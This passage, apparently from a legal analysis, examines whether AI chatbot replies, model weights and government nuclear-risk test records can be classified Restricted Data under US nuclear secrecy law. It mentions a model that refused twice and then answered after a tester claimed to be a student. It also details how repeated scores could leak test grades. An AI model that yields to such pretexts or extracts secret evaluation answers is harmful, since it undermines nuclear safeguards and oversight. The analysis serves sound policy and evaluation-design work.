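| Weapons | The fact that they have certain safety features | Detailed designs and functional descriptions |
| Nuclear tests | That a US test took place, when, where, and its approximate size | Specific yields of weapons, where they relate to military use |

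Basic science, including theoretical and experimental physics, is also presumed open, as is information solely about public and worker safety. Officials start from these presumptions, which do not settle any particular case. Under the regulation, a new fact in an open area is not necessarily open.

In AI testing, the topic of a question is therefore a weak indicator of whether the answer is secret. A model could answer the same prompt with a general explanation of how a plant produces nuclear material or with a precise account of one of the plant's critical steps.

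### How information leaves the category

The director of the Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data, and the director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security uses the same seven criteria to decide whether to declassify it. DOE must review its guides at least every five years and declassify any topic that no longer meets the standard. Members of the public and people with access to Restricted Data can propose that DOE declassify something, but those with access must send their proposals by secure means.

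Declassifying information does not by itself change the markings on the documents that contain it. An authorized person has to review each document, because it may also contain information that is still secret. Restricted Data has no expiry date, even in a document that also contains national security information that has one. If DOE refuses a request to declassify a document, the requester can appeal to an interagency panel over the national security information in it, but DOE makes the final decision on the Restricted Data.

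Information remains Restricted Data after a leak, even if a newspaper publishes it, although DOE will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. A model trained on the open internet might therefore have absorbed information that is still legally secret.

### The neighboring categories

Several other labels appear on government documents about nuclear subjects. Formerly Restricted Data and transclassified foreign nuclear information are categories derived from Restricted Data, and both remain classified. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) and controlled unclassified information (CUI) are not classified, but the government still limits who may see them.

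| Category | Legal basis | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act, section 11(y) | The Act, by subject; DOE rules on new information | DOE declassifies it or moves it to another category |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(d) | DOE and the Defense Department together | Both agree to declassify it or to return it to Restricted Data |
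| Transclassified foreign nuclear information | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(e) | DOE and the Director of National Intelligence together | DOE declassifies it or the comparable US information, or both agree to return it to Restricted Data |
| National security information | Executive Order 13526 or its successor | An official authorized under the order | A set date or event arrives, or an official declassifies it |
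| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Atomic Energy Act, section 148 | DOE reviewing officials | DOE decides that it no longer needs control |
| Controlled unclassified information | Executive Order 13556 | The agency responsible for it, using categories approved by the National Archives | The agency removes the controls |

Formerly Restricted Data exists because soldiers need to know certain facts about the weapons they handle. Before moving information into this category, DOE and the Defense Department must agree that the government can adequately protect it in the same way as other defense secrets. Under section 142(d), as printed in the U.S. Code's 2019 edition, the government may not pass the information to another country without a formal agreement for cooperation. The two departments can also return information to the Restricted Data category, under an amendment to section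 142 that appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 4310* (2012), on the defense bill for fiscal year 2013.

Transclassified foreign nuclear information is a similar category for intelligence analysts. It covers the nuclear programs of foreign countries other than Britain and Canada, and of groups within those countries. It excludes any evaluation of foreign information that relies on US Restricted Data, unless officials specifically transfer the evaluation into the category. An analyst who compares a report in this category with what US designers know can therefore produce Restricted Data.

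National security information is the category most likely to be confused with Restricted Data in an AI test, because the same report may contain both. For example, a sentence about which network the testers used may be national security information, while the next sentence, about a weapon, may be Restricted Data. If someone with the right authority removes the sentence about the weapon, the rest of the report is still classified, and its new markings must show whether and when that classification expires.

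Declassified information about nuclear weapons isn't always free to publish. Section 148 of the Act lets DOE control some of the weapons information it has declassified or removed from Restricted Data, along with some unclassified information about the design and security of certain nuclear facilities. This is called unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI). DOE may control it only where release could reasonably be expected to have serious effects, for instance by making theft, sabotage or illegal weapons production more likely. UCNI is one of many types of controlled unclassified information (CUI), the general label for sensitive government information that isn't classified. CUI also includes personal records and some law enforcement material, so a document that contains it may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

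### Four harmless examples

A textbook on power reactors covers the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, which is the third part of the definition, but it is not Restricted Data. The government has declassified this area, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* treats information on civilian power reactors as open. The presumption also covers the fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling used fuel, except for enrichment technology. A chapter on enrichment would be safe to publish if it kept to the general description and theory found in any such book, but an author who had worked at an enrichment plant and added practical details from memory would need a DOE review before publishing.

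The date and place of a past US nuclear test are declassified facts about a weapon. So is the approximate size of the explosion, which DOE gives in ranges such as "20–150 kilotons". Releasing the range does not release the exact figure. Someone who knows that figure from classified work should be careful about describing it as near the top or bottom of the range, since that would narrow the range DOE has published.

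An engineering student with no government contract who calculates how long a power station's fuel will last has created new information on a subject named in the Act. Part 1045 applies to her because it covers any person, including a company, who generates information that could be Restricted Data. However, there is a strong presumption that information about civilian reactors is not Restricted Data. If the Secretary or Deputy Secretary classified her result anyway, DOE would have to announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but would not have to say what it was about. A calculation about weapon design would raise the harder question at issue in *United States v. Progressive*, in which the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

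If a historian collects several hundred unclassified published articles about the uranium industry and arranges them by year, the collection is normally unclassified too. Part 1045 allows two exceptions.

Association occurs when two or more facts combine to make a classified statement. Suppose an unclassified report mentions a program's code name, and an unclassified shipping record shows a supplier delivering a particular part under that name. A memo that combines these facts could reveal that the program uses that part, and a derivative classifier may classify the memo on that basis.

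The other exception is compilation, in which a large number of similar items becomes sensitive because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the set is complete. A derivative classifier can classify a compilation only if a guide covers it; otherwise the decision goes to the director of the Office of Classification. The resulting document never has separate markings for each paragraph, so readers cannot identify and remove the secret part as they could with an ordinary classified report.

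Selection is the part of this rule that depends most on who did the work. If the historian chooses articles by searching a library catalog, a reader learns little from the choice beyond what the catalog shows. But a retired weapons designer who picks the twelve articles that got the physics right adds a judgment that is in none of them, and that judgment may be classified even though anyone can read the articles.

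## Whether text written by a model can be Restricted Data

Suppose a member of the public asks a commercial chatbot about nuclear weapons, and the reply includes a design detail that the weapons laboratories keep secret. Nobody stole a document, and neither the user nor anyone at the company has a clearance. The law does not clearly settle whether that reply is Restricted Data. The only court decision on a similar question concerned a magazine article.

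The argument that it is Restricted Data has five steps:

1. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, whoever creates it.
2. The Act reaches information that private people and companies create without government help.
3. A model's text counts as data.
4. Information can be Restricted Data even if every ingredient came from a public source.
5. Some model outputs are therefore Restricted Data from the moment the model produces them.

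In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on a Princeton University technology policy blog, Zhang and Henderson accept most of this argument. They see "a high chance" of liability for an output that communicates Restricted Data, even if the model drew only on public sources. The argument is strong for text that a model writes during a government test, but much weaker for text the same model writes for the public.

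### Data with no particular author

The Act's definition covers "all data" on its subjects and does not mention who produced the data. The *Introduction* to Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations likewise covers anyone who generates potential Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson read the Act the same way and include a student's independent discovery.

Even if Congress was thinking of human scientists in 1946 and 1954, that does not help a developer much. Part 1045 defines a "person" as an individual, a company, a university, a government body or a similar entity. Software is not on the list, but the company that runs the model and the user who typed the question are both covered. The duty to get a DOE review before public release falls on anyone who "generates or possesses" the material, so it does not matter much which of them counts as the author.

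The argument that a model's text can be Restricted Data applies only to the few replies that reach subjects DOE still protects, because DOE's presumptions and the undue-risk test already exclude most of what a chatbot writes about nuclear physics. This answers a better objection, that the definition is too broad to apply literally.

### Information created outside the government

Information that private parties generate outside a government contract needs a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. It is unclear whether that decision makes the information Restricted Data or only confirms that it already was. If the decision makes it Restricted Data, almost nothing a public chatbot has written qualifies, because no such decision has been signed about it.

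The regulation has evidence for both readings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* provides that DOE "may classify" privately generated information, and that this "may only be done in writing" by one of the two officials. If the Act had already classified the information, they would have little left to do. But the Code's list of officials' duties requires the Secretary to determine whether private information "is classified as RD", which suggests the answer exists before the Secretary decides. The presumption that new information is Restricted Data until officials rule on it also makes no exception for private information.

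The older wording does not resolve the conflict. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) first allowed DOE to classify "RD which is privately generated", which makes sense only if the information was Restricted Data before DOE acted. But the next paragraph required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide "personally and in writing" before private information could be classified. DOE described its 2018 rewrite of the section as rewording for clarity, so the new text probably does not reflect a change in its position.

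The better reading seems to be that the signature creates the status, because this gives effect to the only section written specifically for private information. But the government is not bound to accept that reading and could rely on the Act itself, as it did in 1979, before Part 1045 existed.

The answer may also depend on whether the information is new. If a chatbot works out a detail that DOE keeps secret, the government can argue that the detail was already Restricted Data and the model only produced another copy. The case for requiring a signature is much stronger if the model works out something that no laboratory knew, because that information is plainly private in origin.

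DOE designed the signature rule for a small number of known companies. Its best-known use was in 2001, when DOE classified some information about SILEX, an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium. When the Code of Federal Regulations changed in 2018, DOE said very few private entities had access to Restricted Data, and mentioned holders of access permits and companies working on isotope separation. A cabinet secretary could not review a chatbot's replies one at a time, although one written decision could perhaps cover a whole kind of information.

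The Secretary's duty also concerns information generated by "persons in the United States". Many strong models come from foreign companies that publish their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run them. If someone in Ohio runs such a model at home, the person generating the text is in the United States. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a reply from a chatbot running on the developer's computers abroad.

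### Whether a model's text is data

Information can be Restricted Data in any medium, including a chat log, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The weapons laboratories, for example, have long protected the results of computer simulations.

A laboratory has some idea how far to trust a simulation, which solves equations that its developers chose. A language model instead produces likely text, in which a correct detail may appear among several wrong ones stated just as confidently. It is doubtful that a correct guess conveys a fact to a reader who has no way of telling it from the wrong ones.

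If a model gives the right value of a secret quantity in one reply out of a thousand, and plausible wrong values in the rest, the user learns almost nothing. If it is right nine times out of ten, the user can find the value by asking several times and taking the most common answer. The harm therefore depends on how reliable the model is across many replies, but a derivative classifier normally examines one document at a time. A single page containing the correct value might well be classified in either case, particularly if a cleared expert had selected it.

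### Putting public facts together

Officials can classify facts by association or compilation, so a document made up entirely of public facts may be classified. A single published fact may also still be classified, which is why DOE requires a review of new documents that draw on such material from the open literature.

If DOE has already declassified a subject, the director of the Office of Classification may not classify new information in it that has been "widely disseminated in the open literature".

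One of the director's criteria is whether information is readily apparent to knowledgeable observers. This criterion could become a weaker ground for keeping model output secret as models become more capable and more dangerous. If any competent physicist with a chatbot can reach a conclusion in an afternoon, it is harder to argue that the conclusion is not readily apparent. DOE could answer that "knowledgeable observers" means people working from their own knowledge, but Part 1045 does not define the phrase.

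### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance writer, had worked from public material and interviews with scientists and DOE employees. The government sued to stop the article.

The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if its information came from public sources, because the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". It would need the same argument to claim that a chatbot's text was Restricted Data if the chatbot had drawn only on public sources.

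Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin issued a temporary order against the magazine and then, in March 1979, a preliminary injunction that blocked publication until the case was decided. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build the bomb faster, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. He reasoned that freedom of speech did not have to protect information that could end all speech.

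The ruling gives less support to the argument about public facts than people often suppose. Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, so he did not have to decide whether a combination of purely public facts could be Restricted Data. He did remark that Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant information and put it together. That remark is probably the most useful part of the opinion for anyone arguing that model outputs can be Restricted Data, because a model can now do much of the sorting for a user who lacks the expertise.

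The case ended without a final decision. In September 1979 the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, published a letter containing much of the same information as the magazine's article. The government then dropped the case, the appeal lapsed, and the magazine printed the article that autumn.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, describes *Progressive* as the only case in which a court has squarely addressed information that is secret from birth. It adds that the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Because *Progressive* is a district court opinion, it does not bind even other judges of the same court. The ruling was also preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed it. A judge in a case about a chatbot would certainly read *Progressive*, since there is no closer precedent,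 but could disagree with it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

A test run from 1964 to 1967 at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory resembles today's tests of AI models more closely than the court case does. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from public knowledge. It paid three young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to try, with at most two working at a time. The effort took about three person-years, and the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the resulting design credible.

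When the physicists needed the result of an experiment, they described the experiment on paper, and experienced weapons designers worked out what would have happened and told them. A real country would have had to carry out the experiment. But the answers came from people who knew the secrets, and such feedback can guide someone toward the right design even when the people giving it are careful. Testers who tell a model which of its attempts was closest can guide it in the same way.

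The laboratory classified its summary report and eventually released a version with long deletions. This suggests that the government treats even conclusions drawn from open sources as secret. The evidence is not conclusive, because outsiders cannot tell whether the deletions hide the physicists' own reasoning or the experts' comments on it.

The experiment also doesn't show how privately generated information would be treated, because the physicists worked for a government laboratory on a government project and no Secretary had to approve classifying their work. It is a fair precedent for a model that NNSA tests in a classified setting, where the questions, replies and grading all belong to a government program.

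### What happened to John Phillips's paper

Writers on AI and nuclear secrecy often cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act. If so, the Act was applied to a private person who used only public sources.

Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, a summary of a *Fast Company* article, reports instead that Phillips's supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave the paper an A and then removed it from circulation because he was alarmed by how easily Phillips had gathered the information. When he agreed to advise Phillips, Dyson set the condition that he would provide no classified information. Phillips used textbooks, declassified reports and inquiries to companies that sold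 equipment and materials.

Both accounts could be true, since Dyson might have withdrawn the paper before officials acted. But Zhang and Henderson do not say which official classified it or when, and Briefly does not mention any government action. What happened to the paper remains unverified. DOE did not exist in 1976, and the rule requiring a written decision came much later. So even if the government did classify the paper, the episode would show what officials once believed they could do, but little about the procedure they must follow now.

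### Secret from the moment of creation

The conclusion that some outputs are Restricted Data as soon as they are generated is strongest inside a government program. Part 1045 counts information "produced by or for" the government as government information. When an NNSA employee questions a model on a government system as part of an official test, the reply seems to qualify. The Secretary's signature is not needed, and the presumption that new weapons information is Restricted Data applies from the start.

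For a public chatbot, the conclusion depends on the disputed reading of the Secretary's role. If text is Restricted Data from the moment the model generates it, a company and its customers may have been producing and storing it for months without any way of knowing. Officials have not publicly acted as though this were the case, but that offers little reassurance, since a prosecutor or a new Secretary could take a different view.

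### The free speech objection

The First Amendment limits what the government can do about a model's text, even if the text is Restricted Data. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect what people write with a language model as an extension of the user's own speech, although the model would not have speech rights. They rely partly on the rights of listeners. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda, so the reader's rights could give a chatbot's reply some protection.

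An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume that such orders are unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They also point out that classification had not stopped the newspapers, and that the government had to go to court. It would also have to go to court if an AI company refused to withdraw a model.

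Text about nuclear weapons is more likely to meet this test than most speech. Mark and Scher note that in *Progressive* the government had direct evidence of how destructive the bomb was. But a court also needs evidence of what the text would add to what is already public. A reply that saves an expert an hour in a library does not cause irreparable damage. The government would have to explain what was new in the reply, probably in secret filings that the company's lawyers might not be allowed to see.

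Licensing rules face an easier test. According to Mark and Scher, a rule that requires approval before speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify a refusal. DOE's requirement that material be reviewed before public release looks like a licensing rule when it applies to a company with no government contract. Part 1045's criteria and presumptions supply standards, but the provision requiring review sets no deadline, and a developer that waited months for an answer would have a reasonable complaint.

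Courts have sometimes sided with the government when free speech conflicted with national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. In a 2008 case, a district court let charges stand against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the engineer's argument that code is speech. Neither case involved a member of the public talking to a chatbot.

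Mark and Scher cite a broader criticism that Morland made in 2005. The Act covers the "utilization" of nuclear weapons as well as their design, so on a literal reading it restricts discussion of how the country would use them, a public policy question on which voters need information. A chatbot would raise this problem far more often by answering questions about nuclear strategy than by answering requests for a blueprint.

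None of this changes the definition of Restricted Data. A court could accept that a reply is Restricted Data and still refuse to block it. It could also read the Act narrowly to avoid the constitutional question, perhaps by adopting the view that private information is not Restricted Data until the Secretary signs.

### Model weights

If a model can produce a secret, its weights might be secret too. Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. A model with open weights might be "born secret" if someone can retrieve nuclear secrets from it, because filtering such a model is extremely difficult. The company can filter the outputs of a closed model, which users can reach only through the company's own service, so perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data.

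The distinction is a sensible guide to danger, but it fits the regulation poorly. Part 1045 defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A document in a locked safe is still classified. Likewise, if a model's weights contain a weapon secret, keeping them on a company's servers behind a filter would reduce the chance of disclosure without changing their status. The company's engineers, who can run the model without the filter, would be handling Restricted Data without clearances.

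A better approach might be to look at how the model arrives at the answer. Some models memorize passages from their training data and can repeat them almost word for word, so weights that hold a memorized secret are rather like a compressed file. Other answers come from general ability in physics and mathematics, and no secret exists until the model derives it. Nobody treats a physicist as a classified document just because she could work out a secret. Weights that can only derive a secret seem more like the physicist than the file.

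Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights "attributable to" the nuclear information would be secret, but in most cases current methods probably can't find those weights among trillions of others. An official who wanted to classify a model would therefore probably have to classify all of it, including unrelated abilities such as writing poetry and fixing software. Officials must also weigh the benefits of publication, and losing a major commercial product would count heavily against classification.

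Mark and Scher argue that free speech law protects a model's weights less than it protects text. They think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which give instructions to a machine rather than express ideas between people. They compare weights with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which a federal appeals court declined to extend protection in 1999. That decision is not binding, and a critic could reply that a language model's whole function is expression. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could stop a company from releasing weights more easily than from publishing text.

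Waiting is also riskiest with open release, because neither the company nor the government can get the weights back once people have copied them. With a closed model, the company can still change the filters after a warning.

### Wrong, unnoticed, duplicated and leaked text

A model's false description of a weapon is not a fact, and it is hard to see how it could pose an undue risk. But officials have a reason not to treat wrong answers as automatically unclassified. If they classified only the correct ones, a developer could learn which answers were correct by seeing which ones officials classified. Many replies would also be partly right, and one error does not make the correct details around it unclassified.

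A correct reply that nobody recognizes is a harder case. A student might ask a chatbot a question, get a long answer with one accurate secret in the middle, and close the window. If text becomes Restricted Data when it is created, the reply is Restricted Data and the company's log of it is classified matter. Until 2018, people had to submit information for review if they believed it might be Restricted Data. DOE then removed the reference to belief, because a person's belief may be unreliable, and now requires a review of any material that "potentially contains" Restricted Data. This rule works in an office where everyone has had training, but it cannot work for a company that has millions of conversations a day and nobody who knows the secrets.

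The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD), and Transclassified Foreign* has a rule against commenting on the accuracy of published secrets. This rule would probably stop a cleared person who saw the reply from telling the company that it was correct. A private chat may not count as literature, but the reason for the rule still applies, because a comment would confirm that the model was right.

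A model could write the same words in an NNSA test on a classified cloud and on the company's public service. The test reply comes from a government program, and staff must protect it at the highest level and category it might contain until someone reviews it. If they keep it for more than 180 days, a derivative classifier must examine it. The public reply is private information, with no derivative classifier to examine it and perhaps no legal status until the Secretary signs. The government could argue that the test had shown the information to be Restricted Data and that the public copy was the same information. The company would have difficulty disputing this, because NNSA may never have told it what the model wrote.

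Text that quotes a leaked document is the easiest case. The model has only repeated information the government produced, so the rule for private information does not help the company. Unless DOE has since declassified the document, the passage is still classified, and so is the copy in the company's training data. The company may not know that either is classified, because a forgery can look just as official and people with access are not allowed to confirm whether a document is real.

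### Guidance for developers

As of August 2026, the subparts of Part 1045 that define terms, assign duties and explain how officials identify Restricted Data did not mention AI. DOE may have addressed model outputs in classification guides or bulletins that outsiders cannot read, but most developers have no official position to follow.

Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds at which a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to tell developers how to test whether a model has reached them. They consider this most urgent for models with open weights. They argue that private conversations with officials might be enough for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will reach the same capability and need an established process. They want the thresholds and tests to cover AI systems that do research on their own, because a system with the right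 tools might reconstruct a secret that its weights do not contain.

Zhang and Henderson also think federal law may leave the states little room to legislate. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons, but the governor vetoed it. They note that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law on the subject, so courts might strike down the nuclear parts of similar laws. This makes the lack of clear federal guidance more serious, because states may be unable to fill the gap.

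At the end of their post, they question whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, the government should perhaps concentrate on later steps in making a weapon. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium are the obvious example, and would work whether or not the text was secret. But these controls would not settle what a company should do with a reply already in its logs.

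Under Part 1045, any person may write to the director of DOE's Office of Classification with a question about classification policy, and the director will try to reply within 60 days. A developer could ask whether a public chatbot's reply can be Restricted Data before the Secretary has signed a decision, and it would not need to quote any of the model's output.

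## Whether test questions, scores and conclusions are Restricted Data

In a nuclear-risk test, testers write questions and an answer key, grade the model's replies and make notes, then turn the grades into scores, a conclusion and advice for the developer. NNSA's work with Anthropic also produced a list of warning signs, several hundred invented prompts and a classifier. Part 1045 does not mention any of these items by name, and DOE does not publish its detailed classification guides, so outsiders have to work out each item's classification status from the general rules and from what Anthropic has disclosed.

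In the table, "documented" means that a point appears in a regulation or in a statement by a party to the tests. "Inferred" means that it follows from the general rules but nobody has confirmed it publicly.

| Product of the test | Likely status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Some are shareable; a full set by weapons experts may be classified | Documented that NNSA shared examples; the rest inferred |
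| Answer key | Restricted Data where it covers protected subjects | Inferred |
| Transcripts | Protected as possible Restricted Data until a review | Documented as a general rule |
| Graders' notes | Restricted Data where they confirm or correct a protected detail | Inferred from DOE's rule on annotations |
| Scores by topic | Depends on how narrow the topic is | Inferred |
| Overall score | Usually not Restricted Data, but may be national security information | Inferred; NNSA does share "high-level metrics" |
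| Conclusion that a model does or does not help | Usually not Restricted Data if general; an alarming one is harder to release | Inferred |
| Guidance to the developer | Not Restricted Data if broad | Documented that NNSA shares some; status inferred |
| NNSA's list of risk indicators | Controlled, probably not classified | Documented that Anthropic's team has it; type of control inferred |
| Synthetic prompts | Probably unclassified | Inferred from how Anthropic made them |
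| Classifier | Probably unclassified | Inferred from its use on commercial traffic |

### Why marking an answer correct gives away the secret

If a model gives five different values for a secret quantity and a weapons expert marks the third as correct, the expert has disclosed the value as fully as if she had written it down. The reader already had all five values and only needed to know which was right. This kind of disclosure is called confirmation, and it makes grading the most sensitive part of a test.

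The Department of Energy (DOE) has a "no comment" policy that prohibits confirming classified information to unauthorized people. *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2, "No Comment" Policy on Classified Information* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let an unauthorized person find classified information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. The policy applies to DOE and contractor employees who have access to classified information, so it covers laboratory staff who test models. Anyone who intentionally confirms such information to an unauthorized person faces sanctions, which can be criminal in serious cases.

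Saying that a design won't work also counts as a comment. In training slides on the policy, the Department of Energy (2014) treats whether something will work as part of its accuracy. One of its examples of a forbidden remark is an employee dismissing a published weapon design as a joke. A laboratory tester should therefore not tell an uncleared engineer that a design Claude proposed is hopeless, because that would save a serious designer the trouble of trying it.

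Staff can also comment on classified information by pointing to it. According to the slides, an employee may send a colleague a link to a web page that contains classified information with the note "FYI", but may not add a note directing the colleague to the classified paragraph. Staff also may not assemble a collection made up only of sources that contain classified information. If an NNSA tester picked out the 15 replies that contained real secrets and sent them to a developer without a note, the selection would be a comment.

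Declining to comment can also reveal the answer. In an example from the slides, an official answers "no" when asked whether there are nuclear weapons in each of two countries and "no comment" when asked about a third. NNSA would have the same problem if it told reporters that two companies' models were no cause for concern but declined to discuss a third company's. DOE advises staff to consider giving the same general statement in response to any question about a classified subject. Anthropic publishes none of NNSA's results. Whatever its reason, this also prevents readers from drawing conclusions from one missing figure.

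It is less clear whether the policy covers a chatbot's replies to the public. It concerns classified information in the "open literature", which the bulletin defines as publicly available material and the slides define more broadly, to include information outside the federal government. A reply in a customer's private chat fits only the slides' definition. This hardly matters in an NNSA test, because a tester who tells an uncleared person that a secret answer is correct has disclosed Restricted Data directly. Some testers may have even less latitude, as EFCOG, an association of DOE contractors, teaches that cleared workers in programs with additional restrictions must follow those stricter rules.

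### Questions, answer keys and graders' notes

Most test questions, such as one about how fission works, reveal nothing sensitive. But a question can contain a sensitive fact in its premise. "Why does step four fail when the part is too warm?" shows that the process has a fourth step, which fails if the part is too warm. A set of questions can also reveal which steps are difficult, because weapons experts will tend to concentrate on those steps. Under the compilation rule, DOE could classify the set for that reason, even if each question were harmless on its own.

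NNSA gave Anthropic example prompts for the classifier, so it can write questions that it is willing to share. The red-teaming questions may have been more sensitive, because NNSA had reason to choose mild examples for a company to copy and to ask hard questions in its own tests.

An answer key written by someone with classified knowledge confirms that each answer in it is correct. This is true even when every answer comes from a published source, if the author used classified knowledge to decide which source was right. The Department of Energy has a rule for a similar case. If cleared employees annotate a public document to show that a classified passage in it is accurate, a derivative classifier must review the annotated copy, and staff must protect it at the classification level of the information, even though the text was already public.

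A company can avoid this by using an answer key based only on unclassified information, as OpenAI did in its tests of o1, but such a key has the same gaps and errors as the open literature.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, staff treat a transcript of raw model outputs as a working paper until someone reviews it. They must date it, write "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the cover, and mark every page with the highest classification level and category it might contain. A tester can do this without being a derivative classifier, but a derivative classifier must review working papers that contain Restricted Data before they leave the group that produced them. A laboratory therefore should not email transcripts to a developer on the day of the test, even if every reply later proves meaningless.

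Graders' notes are probably the most sensitive test records. A grader who writes "right idea, wrong material" beside a reply tells the reader to keep the idea and change the material. The Department of Energy says in its training slides that a copy of a published book counts as a comment if its owner has written notes in the margins about the accuracy of its technical details, and a graded transcript is much the same.

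Some of the testers' notes describe the model's behavior rather than weapons. For example, "Refused twice, then answered when the tester claimed to be a student" is useful to a developer and does not reveal whether the answer was right. Testers could write such notes on a separate sheet from the start, which would be easier than extracting them later from pages of technical corrections. A derivative classifier would still have to check the sheet if it might contain Restricted Data.

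### A test of 100 questions

To see how much a score can reveal, suppose a laboratory writes 100 questions, each with a single correct answer that is Restricted Data, and a model gets 62 right.

If the developer receives the graded transcript, it has 62 secrets, each marked correct. Answers marked wrong also reveal information. When a question has only two plausible answers, marking one wrong discloses the other. When it has four, marking one wrong improves a guesser's chances from one in four to one in three.

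If the developer receives only a score of 62 out of 100, it learns nothing about any weapon. Even if it had all the questions and the model's answers, it would know only that each answer had about a 62% chance of being right. There are more than 5,000 trillion trillion possible sets of 62 correct answers.

A total score is less safe to release when it is near the highest or lowest possible or when the test is short. A score of 100 confirms every answer, as does a score of 3 on a three-question test. This is one reason to be careful about calling a score "only a number".

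Scores by topic carry an intermediate risk. Suppose the laboratory divides the test into ten topics of ten questions each, and the model gets 10 out of 10 on one of them. The developer hasn't seen the questions, but it can ask its own copy of the model about that topic and now has good reason to believe the replies. The score and the replies may each be unclassified, but together they could confirm that a particular detail is correct. The association rule in Part 1045 covers this kind of combination. The narrower the topic, the stronger the confirmation, so a perfect score on "nuclear engineering" is much safer than a perfect score on a single component.

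Repeated total scores can reveal as much as a graded transcript. Suppose a developer knows the 100 questions on a test and can submit answer sheets as often as it likes, but receives only the total each time. It submits the model's answers and scores 62. It then submits the same answers with question 37 left blank. The answer to question 37 was right if the total falls to 61 and wrong if it stays at 62. The developer can recover every grade this way with 100 totals, the original and one for each of 99 questions left blank in turn. It finds the last grade by subtracting the number of right answers among those 99 from 62.

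A developer who changed many answers at a time could recover the grades from fewer totals, but no method can guarantee recovering every grade from 15 totals or fewer. Each total can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, so 15 totals have at most 101¹⁵ combinations, which is slightly less than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of 100 grades.

Nothing Anthropic has described would allow this method in full, because NNSA keeps the questions and puts them to the model itself. But a developer could use a weaker version by training two versions of a model, one with the published papers on a subject and one without, and asking for a score for each. If the version with the papers got 62 and the other got 48, the papers probably accounted for about 14 correct answers. The developer could find out which papers to trust by testing more versions with smaller differences between them and getting scores for each topic.

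A laboratory can prevent most of this by changing the questions between rounds and by reporting a broad range instead of an exact score, much as DOE publishes ranges for the size of past nuclear tests. The phrase "high-level metrics" suggests that NNSA reports something similar, but Anthropic has not explained what the metrics are.

DOE has not published a threshold at which a score becomes Restricted Data, so the legal status of these scores must be inferred from the rules on association and confirmation. A derivative classifier would presumably ask whether a knowledgeable reader could work back from the score to a protected fact. If not, the score describes a commercial product rather than a weapon. Officials might still classify it as national security information, for example because it shows how well the government can detect a dangerous model.

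### Conclusions and advice to the developer

The conclusion "this model does not give meaningful help with nuclear weapons" describes a model and reveals no design, material or process, so it is hard to see how it could be Restricted Data. Anthropic published something close to this when it concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program. That is not a separate nuclear finding, because the threshold combines nuclear weapons with other kinds and almost all the published evidence was about biology.

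The opposite conclusion would be harder to publish. "The version of this model now on sale gives correct answers about weapon design" contains no weapon data either, but readers could learn from it where to find some. DOE's definition of a comment includes helping an unauthorized person locate classified information, and an official could fairly argue that publishing the sentence does this. A vaguer conclusion, such as "this model needs stronger nuclear safeguards before release", would be much less risky.

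Secrecy therefore applies most strongly to the result the public would most want to know. DOE recognizes an exception, because safety, public health or other concerns may require it to discuss classified information in the open literature. Only the department can make that decision, so a tester who believes the public should be warned cannot invoke the exception alone. Officials are also barred from calling a bad result Restricted Data merely to prevent embarrassment.

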